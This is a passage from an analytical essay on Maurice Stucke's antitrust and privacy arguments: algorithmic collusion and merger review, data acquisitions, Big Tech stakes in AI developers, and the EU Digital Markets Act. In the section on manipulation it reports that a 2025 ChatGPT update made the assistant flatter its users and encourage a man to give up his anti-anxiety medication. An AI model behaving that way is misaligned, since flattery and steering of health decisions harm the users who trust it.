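| 6 to 5 | Both | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 5 to 4 | Both | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 4 to 3 | ProMarket | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Each merger makes collusion easier, but a 7-to-6 merger has less than a third of the effect of a 4-to-3 merger. Stucke's proposal would catch more mergers by including those in markets with more firms, where each merger has a smaller effect.

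Ezrachi and Stucke argue that a merger's effect on collusion depends on which firm is bought. Suppose five of six firms have a discount factor, the weight a firm gives to future profits, of 0.9. The sixth needs cash quickly and has a discount factor of 0.6. It will undercut the others, and collusion will fail. If a rival buys it, the remaining five are all patient enough to collude. An agency could simulate such a purchase in the collusion incubator. A firm may be impatient because it has borrowed heavily and owes its lenders fixed payments. Ezrachi and Stucke do not think an agency should tell a firm how to finance itself. But if the firm's alternative to selling itself is to borrow, they would let the agency count the competitive benefit of that debt when it reviews the merger.

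The model is less helpful for deciding which mergers to challenge. It assumes that the five remaining firms share the market equally. If the merged firm keeps both of its old shares, the other four still earn $100 each in the example and still want to undercut. Speed is a bigger problem, because a period in the model lasts as long as rivals take to respond. If they respond within a day and the interest rate is 10 per cent a year, the discount factor is about 0.9997, and the formula would allow more than 3,000 firms to collude. With software that responds in seconds, the number of firms hardly matters in the formula.

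In practice, the difficulty of settling on a common price without talking is more likely to stop thousands of sellers from colluding. Ivaldi and colleagues also expect settling on a price to get harder as the number of firms grows, but they found little economic research on this. They admit that theory shows which collusive outcomes are possible without predicting whether a given industry will reach one. So the model supports Stucke on the direction of the effect, but his choice of seven firms or six has to be based on evidence like the Bol.com study.

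Rapid price matching also weakens the argument about debt. A firm with a loan payment due on Friday needs cash within days, but a discount raises none if rivals match it at once. Ezrachi and Stucke seem to allow for this when they write that such a firm might discount only if other countermeasures were in place. A delay on matching prices would be one such countermeasure.

### What an agency has to prove

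Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger statute, forbids mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". Stucke emphasizes the word "may". He argues that Congress meant to stop harm in its incipiency, before it had fully developed, and he quotes the Supreme Court's 1967 statement that the law "can deal only with probabilities, not with certainties". Under this incipiency standard, an agency would have to show only "an appreciable danger" of algorithmic collusion after the merger, rather than prove that prices will rise.

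Stucke complains that some judges now act as "fortune tellers". The judge who allowed T-Mobile to merge with Sprint in 2020 wrote that antitrust disputes virtually turn a judge into one. Both sides hire economists to predict the future in detail, and the agency loses if its prediction is not good enough. Stucke also cites the 2023 decision that let Microsoft buy the games company Activision, in which he says the judge required proof that the merger "will" reduce competition. The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in 2025.

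Stucke's reading has support in older cases. In 1986, a federal appeals court used the words "appreciable danger" in a case about hospitals that might coordinate their prices. Even with a lower burden, an agency would need evidence to persuade a judge that the algorithms in a particular market could collude and would be more likely to do so after the merger.

Stucke told the senators that Congress already had proposals to restore the incipiency standard, citing two bills. S.225, introduced by Senator Klobuchar in 2021, would have prohibited mergers that "create an appreciable risk of materially lessening competition". S.3847, introduced by Senator Elizabeth Warren in 2022, would have banned the largest mergers outright. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023, nine months before he testified.

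The agencies did more through their Merger Guidelines, which explain how they decide which mergers to challenge. Stucke cited the 2023 draft. In the final version, published that December, the agencies recognised that pricing algorithms can make it easier for rivals to observe one another. They also lowered the level of concentration at which they presume harm. They measure concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares, and they now presume harm if a merger leaves the total above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. A merger between two of seven equal firms meets this test because it raises the total from about 1,430 to 1,840. Under the previous guidelines the threshold was 2,500, and even a merger between two of six equal firms fell below it.

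Under the guidelines, the agencies can therefore presume harm across the whole range Stucke named, at least when the firms are of similar size. In February 2025 the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, kept the guidelines in force. But merging firms can rebut the presumption, and judges are not bound by it.

Broader merger review will also catch harmless deals. Many 7-to-6 mergers lower costs, and on Bol.com the danger ended at nine sellers, not far above seven. Ezrachi and Stucke accept that enforcers must consider the harm from intervening too much as well as too little. The case for intervening is strongest where the agency can identify the firm whose discounts have kept prices down.

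Ezrachi and Stucke acknowledge the largest gap in merger control, which is that it "won't work" when the switch to algorithmic pricing itself causes the collusion or when firms leave the market on their own. The German petrol stations and the casino hotels adopted their pricing software without merging, so an agency would have had no merger to block even under a stricter Section 7.

### Buying data

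Stucke's other, older concern about mergers has little to do with collusion and is about companies buying others for their data. Stucke and Grunes (2015) argued in *Debunking the Myths over Big Data and Antitrust* that such purchases would become more common. Stucke and Allen Grunes, both former Justice Department antitrust lawyers, developed the argument in a 2016 book, *Big Data and Competition Policy*. Stucke calls a firm whose dominance rests on control of personal data a data-opoly. Stucke (2018) explains in *Should We Be Concerned About Data-opolies?* that such firms seldom raise prices to consumers and are more likely to cause harm by reducing privacy, quality and innovation.

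Merger review can miss this harm because its standard tools concern prices. To define a market, an agency usually asks whether a monopolist could profitably impose a small but lasting price increase, typically 5 per cent. That test does not work for a free service, because raising a price of zero by 5 per cent leaves it at zero. Stucke and Grunes give an example from radio. After Congress relaxed the ownership rules in 1996, the Justice Department reviewed a wave of station mergers for their effect on advertisers, who pay, and ignored the effect on the programmes that listeners got free.

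Stucke and Grunes would count privacy as part of a product's quality. If Google bought DuckDuckGo, a small search engine that offers more privacy, searchers would lose a choice they value, even though neither service charges them. An agency could then ask whether a monopolist could get away with a small but lasting drop in quality. But nobody knows what a 5 per cent drop in privacy would be, and Stucke and Grunes admit that better tools "will not magically appear". *Consumer Financial Data and Non-Horizontal Mergers* (Jeng, Frost and colleagues, 2025) proposes new measures of what merging firms' data sets are worth. These would help an agency see when a firm is buying another for its data, though they would not measure users' loss of privacy.

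Some data deals also fit none of the usual merger categories. Stucke gave a hypothetical example in evidence to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, in which Facebook buys IAC, the owner of Match.com. The two companies do not compete directly, neither supplies the other, and he doubted the deal was really a conglomerate merger. A reviewer might see no problem, although the dating data could help Facebook keep its dominance elsewhere.

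Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014 raised most of these issues. Facebook agreed to pay $19 billion for a company with annual revenue of about $10 million. Many countries require firms to report a merger only if their turnover is high enough, so a popular free service can fall below the threshold. The EU's Digital Markets Act now makes the largest platforms report their acquisitions. The European Commission did review the WhatsApp deal and cleared it. It accepted that WhatsApp and Facebook's own messaging service differed in their privacy policies, but it did not examine how the merger would affect the privacy either offered.

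Stucke and Grunes also worry about purchases made before anyone can see the harm. A company that handles a large share of searches or emails can spot a promising rival long before regulators do. They compare this to a radar that lets a monopolist shoot down planes as they leave distant airfields. In 2013 Britain's Office of Fair Trading reviewed Google's purchase of Waze, a navigation app that relies on its users' traffic reports, and found that Waze had too few users in Britain to be a strong competitor. Stucke and Grunes object that by this logic an authority will always find the competition from a young rival too speculative to protect.

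Waiting for better evidence may not help either. The FTC later sued Facebook, now Meta, over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled against the agency because it had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly, given the competition from TikTok and YouTube. Stucke's critics can fairly say that new competition arrived even though regulators blocked neither purchase. Stucke and Grunes had argued ten years earlier that even a temporary monopoly harms consumers while it lasts.

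Others think the existing rules are good enough. Wright and Dorsey argue that data raises interesting antitrust issues but not unique ones. The think tank ITIF (2017) looked at several mergers between data-rich companies and concluded that ordinary review had produced the correct result. It warned that a broader approach would reduce innovation and leave consumers worse off.

The best argument on that side is that pooled data can improve a product. Waze needed good traffic data to attract users, but it got that data from its users. Google could solve that problem immediately, and drivers would benefit. Stucke and Grunes expected merging firms to make such claims, but they do not say how an agency should weigh a better map against the loss of a future rival. They are more persuasive in answering the claim that data is too cheap and plentiful to matter. They suggest asking any company that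 says so whether it would license its data to competitors, and at what price.

### Stakes in AI developers

A more recent question is whether merger law reaches deals that stop short of a merger. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi describe how large technology companies invested in the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose AI systems on which other firms build products. By 2023 Microsoft had reportedly put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, and Google and Amazon had invested over $2 billion and $4 billion, respectively, in Anthropic. Computing power was scarce, so a developer would take money from a cloud company and spend it on that company's servers. Stucke and Ezrachi fear that the investor gains influence over a firm that might otherwise have displaced it. They argue that the same companies have acquired, copied or eliminated their rivals in other markets.

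ICLE, a law and economics research centre, told Britain's competition authority that these partnerships are minority stakes that do not change who controls the developer, and that they may help start-ups raise capital and reach more customers. The argument about control is weaker in the United States, where Section 7 covers the purchase of "any part" of a company's stock if competition may suffer. The argument about capital has held up better, since Anthropic still develops models that compete with Google's despite Google's stake in it. It is unclear whether a developer that depends on its investors for computing power could survive a dispute with them.

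US agencies have done little to investigate AI partnerships. Vickers and May (2025), in *AI partnerships proliferate amid lax US antitrust scrutiny*, think the deals would be easy to challenge under a corporate governance rule that enforcers have recently revived. Stucke and Ezrachi accept that cheaper computing, open models and easy switching between developers could keep the market competitive without intervention. If they don't, Stucke and Ezrachi suggest agencies consider structural separation more often, which would mean splitting businesses that one company now combines. They do not say which businesses should be split or what evidence would justify it.

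## Regulation in advance: the EU Digital Markets Act and US reform

Stucke doubts that even a breakup would protect people's privacy. In *Data Competition Won’t Protect Your Privacy*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) that draws on his book *Breaking Away*, he imagines that Google has sold YouTube and parts of its advertising business, that Instagram and WhatsApp have become independent companies, and that competition has cut the middlemen's share of spending on display ads from 35 to 10 per cent. Newspapers would be better off and might pay for more investigative reporting. But the companies, now more numerous, would still make money by tracking people and influencing what they do. Stucke therefore thinks privacy and consumer law must also change how firms make money, whereas many reformers expect privacy to improve once markets open up.

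### Can more competition make privacy worse?

Behavioural advertising targets individuals using data about what they do online and offline, while contextual advertising matches ads to the subject of the page, such as fitness ads in a running magazine. Stucke (2025) begins his argument in *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* with revenue, citing an estimate by the UK competition authority that publishers earned about 70 per cent less when they could not sell personalised ads but competed with others who could. The estimate describes a publisher that loses advertisers to its rivals because it alone has given up tracking. It therefore supports a rule that binds every publisher, but probably overstates the revenue they would lose under one.

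Stucke infers that new rivals will have to track people too, as TikTok does. He and Ezrachi call this toxic competition. Privacy International's *What is the Digital Markets Act* starts from the opposite premise, that privacy needs effective competition. *Great Expectations Placed on the Draft of the EDPB-EC's Joint Guidelines* reports that EU authorities have taken a similar view in draft guidelines, expecting more open markets to give people more services with good privacy protection.

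Some of Stucke's own examples support his opponents. He told Lynn Parramore that Facebook had to be more restrained about collecting data while MySpace was a serious rival, in *Giant Tech Firms Plan to Read Your Mind and Control Your Emotions*. He and Ezrachi partly blame Apple's revenue-sharing deal with Google for the obscurity of DuckDuckGo, a more private search engine, in *Beware of the Toxic Innovation*, an INET article about their book *How Big-Tech Barons Smash Innovation* (2022). If they are right, a law that gave DuckDuckGo a fair chance would improve privacy through competition alone. Stucke accepts that competition helps when firms' incentives match their users' interests. His claim is limited to markets that run on behavioural advertising, but even there DuckDuckGo looks like an exception.

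He also argues that making people the legal owners of their data, as some reformers propose, wouldn't let them solve the problem by bargaining. An owner can't put a sensible price on data without knowing how companies will use it, and one person's choice affects others. For example, the police can trace someone who never took a DNA test through a relative who did. An owner whose friends are all on Facebook would also still have to accept its terms.

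Opting out takes too long. Stucke calculates that someone who visits 130 websites a day and spends a minute opting out at each would need 2 hours and 10 minutes, more than the 1.2 hours a day Americans spend eating and drinking. Some states let people's browsers opt out automatically, which removes most of that work, though companies can ignore requests from people who live elsewhere. By mid-2025, 20 states had general privacy laws, and 18 of them gave residents some right to opt out of profiling. Outside California, which was still writing its rules, that right covered only decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as those on loans, housing and jobs, so a gambling app could still profile its users to make them bet more.

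Stucke would therefore make privacy the default, require firms to ask for consent first, and ban "dark patterns", designs that make refusing harder than agreeing. *Comments on the interplay of the EU DMA and the GDPR* objects that consent has already failed in Europe, where people face ever more requests. The best evidence for Stucke's approach comes from Apple, which made iPhone apps ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. By April 2022 about 75 per cent of users had refused. Short, clear questions can work, but people who have to answer dozens a day will probably stop reading them.

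Pinto, Sokol and Zhu (2024) review the evidence in *The Antitrust and Privacy Interface* and find that privacy laws can increase market concentration, partly through compliance costs, and may even erode privacy. Stucke agrees in part. California lets people refuse tracking across websites, but a company can still use most of the data it collects on its own services. This rule does little harm to Facebook but a lot to a newspaper that relies on outside trackers. In an INET article accompanying his 2025 paper, Stucke proposes ending the distinction between data collected on a company's own services and data collected by tracking people across websites. That would remove the advantage for large ecosystems, but small firms would still find compliance harder to afford.

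Ending behavioural advertising would also leave some manipulation in place. Gambling apps earn their money from bets rather than ads. Stucke describes how an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, and how it encouraged one man to give up his anti-anxiety medication. ChatGPT carried no ads at the time, but a company that relies on subscriptions also wants its customers to come back.

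### What the Digital Markets Act requires

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, regulates "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms many businesses need in order to reach customers. The European Commission normally designates a company as a gatekeeper if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and its platform has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. The DMA's duties apply in advance (ex ante), so the Commission need not first prove that a practice harmed competition. A gatekeeper may not, for example, rank its own products above those of its rivals. It must tell the Commission about planned acquisitions of digital businesses, and if it systematically breaks the rules, the Commission can temporarily ban it from certain acquisitions. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, or 20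 per cent for repeated breaches.

The DMA also requires gatekeepers to get a person's consent before combining data from their different services or using data from other companies' services to target ads. Bruegel's *Europe’s digital competition law can give users more effective control* presents these limits as another chance to tackle misleading consent requests, because authorities had not applied the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, to them thoroughly enough.

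Stucke judges the DMA favourably but briefly. He says it will "perhaps" make digital markets more open, but will "not necessarily" promote privacy and well-being. He told Parramore that the European proposals were "necessary but they're not sufficient", because none of them had really taken on behavioural advertising. When a reader thought the DMA would stop companies from selling the use of personal data, Stucke replied that, if so, behavioural advertising would be dead within months.

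He also sees a conflict between giving more firms access to data and protecting that data. Many firms can use the same data without using it up, so the DMA and similar laws try to widen access. But a phone's location is useful to a navigation app, a health department, an advertiser and a stalker, and not all four uses benefit society. In their criteria for judging innovation policy, Ezrachi and Stucke put the value of an innovation first, along with the incentives behind it and the diversity of innovation.

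Stucke made most of these comments before March 2024, when the first gatekeepers had to comply. He discusses the general approach and does not go through the duties one by one or assess how the Commission has enforced them.

### Four rights compared

In his 2023 testimony, Stucke asked Congress for a privacy law that would give people four rights "without penalty". The DMA contains parts of three of them.

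| Right Stucke proposed | Nearest DMA rule |
|---|---|
| Firms need a person's opt-in to collect and use data for behavioural advertising | A gatekeeper needs consent to target ads with combined data or data from other companies' services, but not with data from a single service of its own |
| People can opt out when a firm combines data to profile them | A gatekeeper needs consent before it combines the data |
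| People can opt out of personalised services | People who refuse to let a gatekeeper combine their data must get a less personalised alternative |
| People can limit at the outset what data a firm collects for purposes other than advertising | None |

The DMA protects people from combined profiles even if they do nothing, which is more than Stucke asked for. It falls well short of his proposals on advertising, because it lets Meta use Instagram's data without consent, and that data alone is enough for effective targeting. Other EU laws fill some of the gaps. The GDPR requires firms to have a legal basis for such targeting and to collect only the data they need. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. The DMA also covers only a handful of companies, whereas the rights Stucke proposes would bind firms of every size.

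Stucke's phrase "without penalty" anticipated the DMA's main privacy dispute. In November 2023 Meta began asking Europeans either to accept personalised ads or pay a monthly fee. The Commission decided that this was not a real choice and fined Meta €200 million in April 2025. In December 2025 Meta committed to offering a free version of Facebook and Instagram with less personalised ads. Stucke had written for ProMarket in 2023 that no jurisdiction had yet succeeded in tackling behavioural advertising. Meta's concession is modest, but the company is unlikely to have made it without the law, since 97.6 per cent of its 2024 revenue came from advertising. How much the concession changes Meta's incentives depends on how many people choose the new version.

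### American bills and American courts

The closest American counterpart to the DMA was the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which Senators Amy Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley introduced in 2021. It would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products and from making it hard for rivals' products to work with theirs. Stucke expected such laws to promote competition and thought them better suited to digital markets than existing antitrust law. But he objected, as he had to the DMA, that they did not change the incentives. A Senate committee approved the bill in January 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it. The sponsors reintroduced it in 2023, and it lapsed again in January 2025.

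Without such a law, enforcers must rely on lawsuits. Stucke has criticised the rule of reason for years, and his testimony cites his article "The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of US Antitrust" (2023) on this point. Stucke and Ezrachi conclude that stronger enforcement under President Biden did not noticeably open up digital markets. They point out that Meta's market value rose by nearly $200 billion in a single day in February 2024, just after senators promised new regulation. The rise is weak evidence, because Meta had just reported high profits and announced its first dividend.

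The two federal cases against Google are better evidence. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, but in September 2025 Mehta refused to order this. He banned exclusive contracts and told Google to share some search data with competitors, but he let it keep paying to be the default search engine. Stucke considers defaults very important because most people never change them. In the second case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had monopolised parts of the online advertising market, but she did not order a breakup either.

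*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry*, published by the Mercatus Center, argues that lawsuits after the fact are adequate for AI and data and advance rules would deter investment. A defender could say that the government won both cases and the judges chose proportionate remedies. But nearly five years passed between the search complaint and the remedy, and Google kept its monopoly in the meantime. The outcome has less bearing on Stucke's privacy argument, since he expected little from a breakup. Sharing search data may even add to the problem he describes if the recipients also depend on behavioural advertising.

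### Results of the DMA

The DMA was not much quicker than American litigation, counting the time it took to pass. The Commission proposed it in December 2020, two months after the Justice Department sued Google over search. The first fines came in April 2025, when the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and fined Meta over personalised ads. But the DMA's duties now cover several companies and many practices at once, while each American case deals with one company and starts from the beginning.

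It is harder to say whether markets have become more competitive. According to *The Metrics of the DMA's Success*, the Commission has repeatedly said that the DMA creates opportunities that businesses may or may not take up, and does not aim at particular outcomes. On that view, Google could keep its entire share of search and still comply fully. The Commission had until May 2026 to evaluate the DMA. Three months before that deadline, the Brussels research centre CERRE warned in *DMA@2* (2026) that the compliance reports, the Commission's annual reports and other studies were not a good basis for judging the law's impact. CERRE said that the Commission had concentrated on compliance first, and that the companies had little reason to collect or share the necessary data. It wants the Commission to require them to do so.

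The same gap weakens the case against the DMA. Năsulea and Năsulea (2025) argue in *Rethinking the DMA* that uniform duties may discourage innovation, raise barriers to entry and hurt small businesses through compliance costs and fragmented platforms. These effects are plausible, since a small seller may depend on the integrated services that the DMA restricts. But measuring these harms would require much the same data as measuring the benefits.

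### Extending the argument to AI

Stucke expects generative AI to speed up the race for attention, because companies will use it for whatever their business model rewards. Meta told investors that better AI recommendations had increased the time people spent on Facebook by 8 per cent in 2024, and on Instagram by 6 per cent. In the six months to January 2025, the number of advertisers using its AI tools to create ads rose from one million to over four million. Stucke predicts ads that read a viewer's face and change to produce the desired emotion. He cites an experiment in which software that analysed the expressions of people watching ads was about 90 per cent accurate. But recognising an emotion is much easier than controlling what someone buys, and Meta's figures do not show whether the increase in time spent came from manipulation or from recommendations that people liked better.

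His concern about automated bureaucracy goes beyond advertising. For example, a life insurer's algorithm might weigh hundreds of factors, including a customer's social media posts. The insurer might be unable to explain the price it quotes, but not be very concerned because its profits are rising. If other insurers adopt similar software, the customer can't avoid the problem by switching. In 2023 Stucke told senators that no binding US rules governed how companies designed and used such systems. In its nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the Biden administration had called for an explanation and access to a person who could correct mistakes.

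State privacy laws do cover insurance decisions, but they show how hard it is to write a rule about human review. Stucke finds that in 11 of the 18 states that let people opt out of profiling, a company can avoid the requirement by giving a human a role in the process, however small. The GDPR has a similar weakness. The Blueprint also offers human review as a safeguard, so a law would have to specify that the reviewer can understand the decision and change it.

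Stucke's third concern is control of the technology that other AI products depend on. He and Ezrachi report that Nvidia had about 80 per cent of the market for specialised AI chips, and that in 2021 Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 67 per cent of the market for rented computing infrastructure. Contracts can protect such positions. OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Google and Meta imposed similar limits. A start-up could therefore use these models to disrupt the travel business, for example, but not its own supplier. Stucke and Ezrachi argue that Google attracted phone makers and app developers with an open Android system and tightened its terms once the system was dominant, a strategy they compare to a Venus flytrap.

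Stucke and Ezrachi say that the DMA and the Digital Services Act offer "some, yet incomplete, relief". The DMA's list of regulated services includes cloud computing and virtual assistants but not AI models as such. They think advance rules could be important here, and would add public funding and easier access to inputs for new developers. They also acknowledge the cost to businesses and the risk that intervention in a fast-moving market will miss its target. They relied on a 2023 finding that open models generally performed worse than the best closed ones, but by late 2026 the best open models were only some months behind.

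Stucke and Ezrachi see toxic competition in AI too, so in their view more developers would not necessarily make it safer. Companies hurry to release models with known faults because they fear a rival will be first. A rule that only made it easier to enter the market would add more companies under the same pressure, so Stucke and Ezrachi want regulators to consider what kind of competition their rules encourage.
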